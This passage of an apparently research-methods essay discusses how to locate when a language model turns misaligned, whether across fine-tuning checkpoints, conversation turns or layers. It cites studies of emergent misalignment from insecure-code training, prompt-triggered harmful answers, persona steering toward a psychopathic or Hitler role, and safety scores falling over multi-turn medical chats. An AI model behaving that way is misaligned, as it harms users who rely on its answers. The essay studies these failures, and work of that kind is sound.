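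Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair a model trained only on insecure code by fine-tuning it further on harmless chats. After fine-tuning on 10,000 chats, 0.41% of the model's answers with the coding prompt were still misaligned, which they report is ten times the rate without the prompt. Each mixture and each number of chats was a separate run, so both are control parameters, and the results don't come from successive checkpoints of one run.

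The same jump in performance can also come from either tokens in the prompt or training steps. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters scored 0.3% on six simple tasks, such as finding antonyms. Putting sixteen examples in the prompt raised the score to 89.3%. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same examples raised it to 86.5% with no examples in the prompt. Clearing the context would distinguish the two cases, because the model would lose the ability it gained from the prompt but keep the ability it gained from fine-tuning.

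In the main experiment, frontier models were asked to write the new weights directly, without gradient training. Claude Fable 5.1's edits reached 88.5% accuracy, but this fell to 13% when the prompt was worded differently, while the unedited model with examples stayed at 89%. So the effect of a weight change can also depend on the context.

Some comparisons change both axes at once. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports results for Gemma-2 9B on 23 reasoning tasks. With 30 examples per task, the model scored 52.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 68.8% when it was both fine-tuned and tested with examples in its prompt. With 150 examples, the scores were 69.7% and 78.7%, which narrowed the gap from 16 points to 9. Because the two fine-tuning methods produce different weights, the gap combines an effect of the weights with an effect of the context.

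Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, varied the number of examples in the context together with the strength of a steering vector. The examples showed a chat model answering as a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one. The log-odds of an answer in character closely followed

a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

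where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are fitted constants. The two effects add and there is no interaction term. Suppose b = −4, a = γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, answers in character become the more likely ones at 16 examples, because −4 + √16 = 0. With m = 1, this happens at 9.

On held-out data from Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. The formula fitted averages better than individual results, and it failed when the steering was too strong. Fine-tuning may not add to context in the same way as steering. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) tests this in small models trained on synthetic text. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the equivalent of b, but it also changed what the models knew about the different types of text.

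An experiment can also combine early and late layers from different checkpoints. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) fed the residual stream from the early layers of a base model or its instruction-tuned version into the late layers of either, and measured the logit gap between the tokens the two models preferred at the first point where they disagreed. Averaged over five pairs of models, the tuned late layers moved this gap towards the tuned model's token by 0.76 when they received the base model's state and by 2.44 when they received the tuned model's. The difference between these effects, the interaction, is 1.68, so much of the late layers' effect depended on the early ones. Fitting a rotation between the models left the result almost unchanged, so a mismatch in coordinates doesn't explain it. In OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the late layers had about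 the same effect with either state (3.43 and 3.28).

In a similar test, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an interaction close to zero for digits carried in arithmetic. The control copied the other checkpoint's state for the same problem, so the results exclude the effect of mixing the two checkpoints alone. The test used only 15 pairs of problems, so it could have missed a modest interaction.

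A crossed design can also fail because the model almost never succeeds. In the robot experiments in *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), a checkpoint from step 14,999 succeeded in the same 4 of 40 episodes whether the demonstration in its context was matched or mismatched. It may have ignored the context, or it may have been unable to do the other tasks under any conditions.

No published study seems to cover the full grid of successive checkpoints from one fine-tuning run and successive turns of the same conversations. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) crosses training checkpoints with token positions, but it measures prediction loss, not a switch in behaviour. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) does measure behaviour across turns. The median safety score of the models tested fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns of medical conversations, and medically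 specialised models fell below 4. The models weren't matched checkpoints from before and after specialisation, so other differences between them could explain the steeper fall.

### "At step 200", "at turn 12" and "at layer 20"

To show that a model became misaligned at step 200, a researcher has to give the same test to closely spaced checkpoints before and after that step, preferably in several training runs. Rao and colleagues saw a spike in their adapter at about step 200 and no matching rise in misalignment, but they tested replies only at every 25th checkpoint.

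"Misaligned" also has to be defined by a specific test. Their models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that models with similar overall rates can behave badly in very different ways. If the evidence holds up, the remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint or change the training data. Starting a new conversation won't help with prompts that trigger the behaviour by themselves.

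For "at turn 12" to be the right answer, the weights must stay fixed, the model must refuse the request when it is sent alone, and q must rise sharply between turns 11 and 12. The user can then undo the switch by starting a new conversation, or the developer can shorten the context or delete a misleading note. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps only if that checkpoint refuses when given the same transcript. Developers could also train the model to resist such conversations, even though the switch happens between turns.

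A switch "at layer 20" could mean that a probe first detects the misaligned answer there, that copying activations at that layer transfers the answer, or that the layer's weights cause it. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes the last two, because copying activations shows where information takes effect, and the responsible weights may be elsewhere.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that fine-tuning changed how well models could tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In two models with checkpoints from each stage, exchanging blocks of layers between checkpoints suggested that the change came from weights in the early layers. But at layers from the middle of the network onwards, copying the activations at positions after the text also transferred the change. A researcher who had only copied activations at the middle layers could therefore have attributed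 the change to the wrong layers.

If copying at layer 20 transfers the behaviour, a developer could monitor or adjust the activations there. The adjustment would have to run on every forward pass, because each new token goes through layer 20. Changing only that layer's weights might not work if the layer depends on earlier ones, as the late layers did in Zhou's instruction-tuned models.

### Smooth averages of abrupt runs

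In this invented example, five training runs each switch from 0% to 100% compliance between two neighbouring checkpoints.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
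| 600 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average across runs rises steadily and passes through values that no single run has. Plotting the runs separately shows whether each one switches abruptly or changes gradually. Their spread also shows this, because runs that all changed gradually together would stay close to the average.

We could instead align the runs at the step where each first passes 50% and then average them. This can produce a jump from pure noise, because every run is then below 50% just before that step and above it at the step. We can avoid most of this problem by finding the switch with half of the test questions and plotting the results for the other half.

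Large differences between runs occur in practice. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, varying only the random seed. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be Hitler, while others did in up to 90% of replies. Averages can also make runs look less stable than they are. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) describes training runs that each followed a stable path to a different end point, so the variation around their average was larger than the variation within any single run.

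### What a report should state

A reader can't assign a switch to an axis without the following information. The examples describe an invented test of an agent.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| State | The full context and the agent's files |
| Update rule | Sampling at temperature 1, then a reply from a simulated user with fixed instructions |
| What was frozen | The weights from step 200, the system prompt and the tools |
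| Unit and horizon | One user message and one reply per step, for 20 steps |
| Where the coordinate was fitted | At layer 20 of the original model, on single questions |
| Single runs or averages | 50 separate conversations, with their average |

It matters whether time is measured in steps or tokens, because the same step number can refer to very different amounts of training. The training runs in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* range from 16 sequences of 64 tokens per update (1,024 tokens) to 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens (524,288 tokens).

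Reports of training runs should also state the number of seeds and sometimes the hardware. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that tiny rounding differences could decide whether a network with 12,000 parameters grokked. It recommends reporting the share of runs that grok across many seeds, recording the device and the number of processor threads, and treating a dramatic transition in a single run as a hypothesis. Nobody knows whether rounding matters as much in large models.

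### Limits of the tests

Many models are available only through a company's interface. Outsiders can clear the context, resample replies and sometimes fine-tune the model, as Dubiński's group did with GPT-4o, but they can't copy its activations. Companies may also keep earlier checkpoints private or delete them. If only the first and last checkpoints are available, an experimenter can show that training mattered but not at which steps.

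A full grid also takes a lot of compute. With ten checkpoints, twelve turns and 100 continuations from each combination, one conversation requires 12,000 continuations, most of which contain several further replies. Twenty conversations would require 240,000, and repeating the training with five seeds would raise that to 1.2 million. Researchers can avoid most of these runs by starting with the four corner cells and adding checkpoints and turns only where the results differ.

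Copying activations can put a network into states that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this happens with many methods and mentions experiments that multiplied a feature's strength by up to 15. The departure from normal activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also produce the expected behaviour by activating a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

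Copying a run's own activations back into it is a control for simpler errors. It should change nothing, and Zhou confirmed that it didn't. Measuring how far the altered activations lie from ordinary ones isn't enough to tell whether the alteration is misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this distance grows in both harmless and misleading cases. An ordinary change to the prompt that produces the same switch would be better evidence, because the network then computes its own activations.
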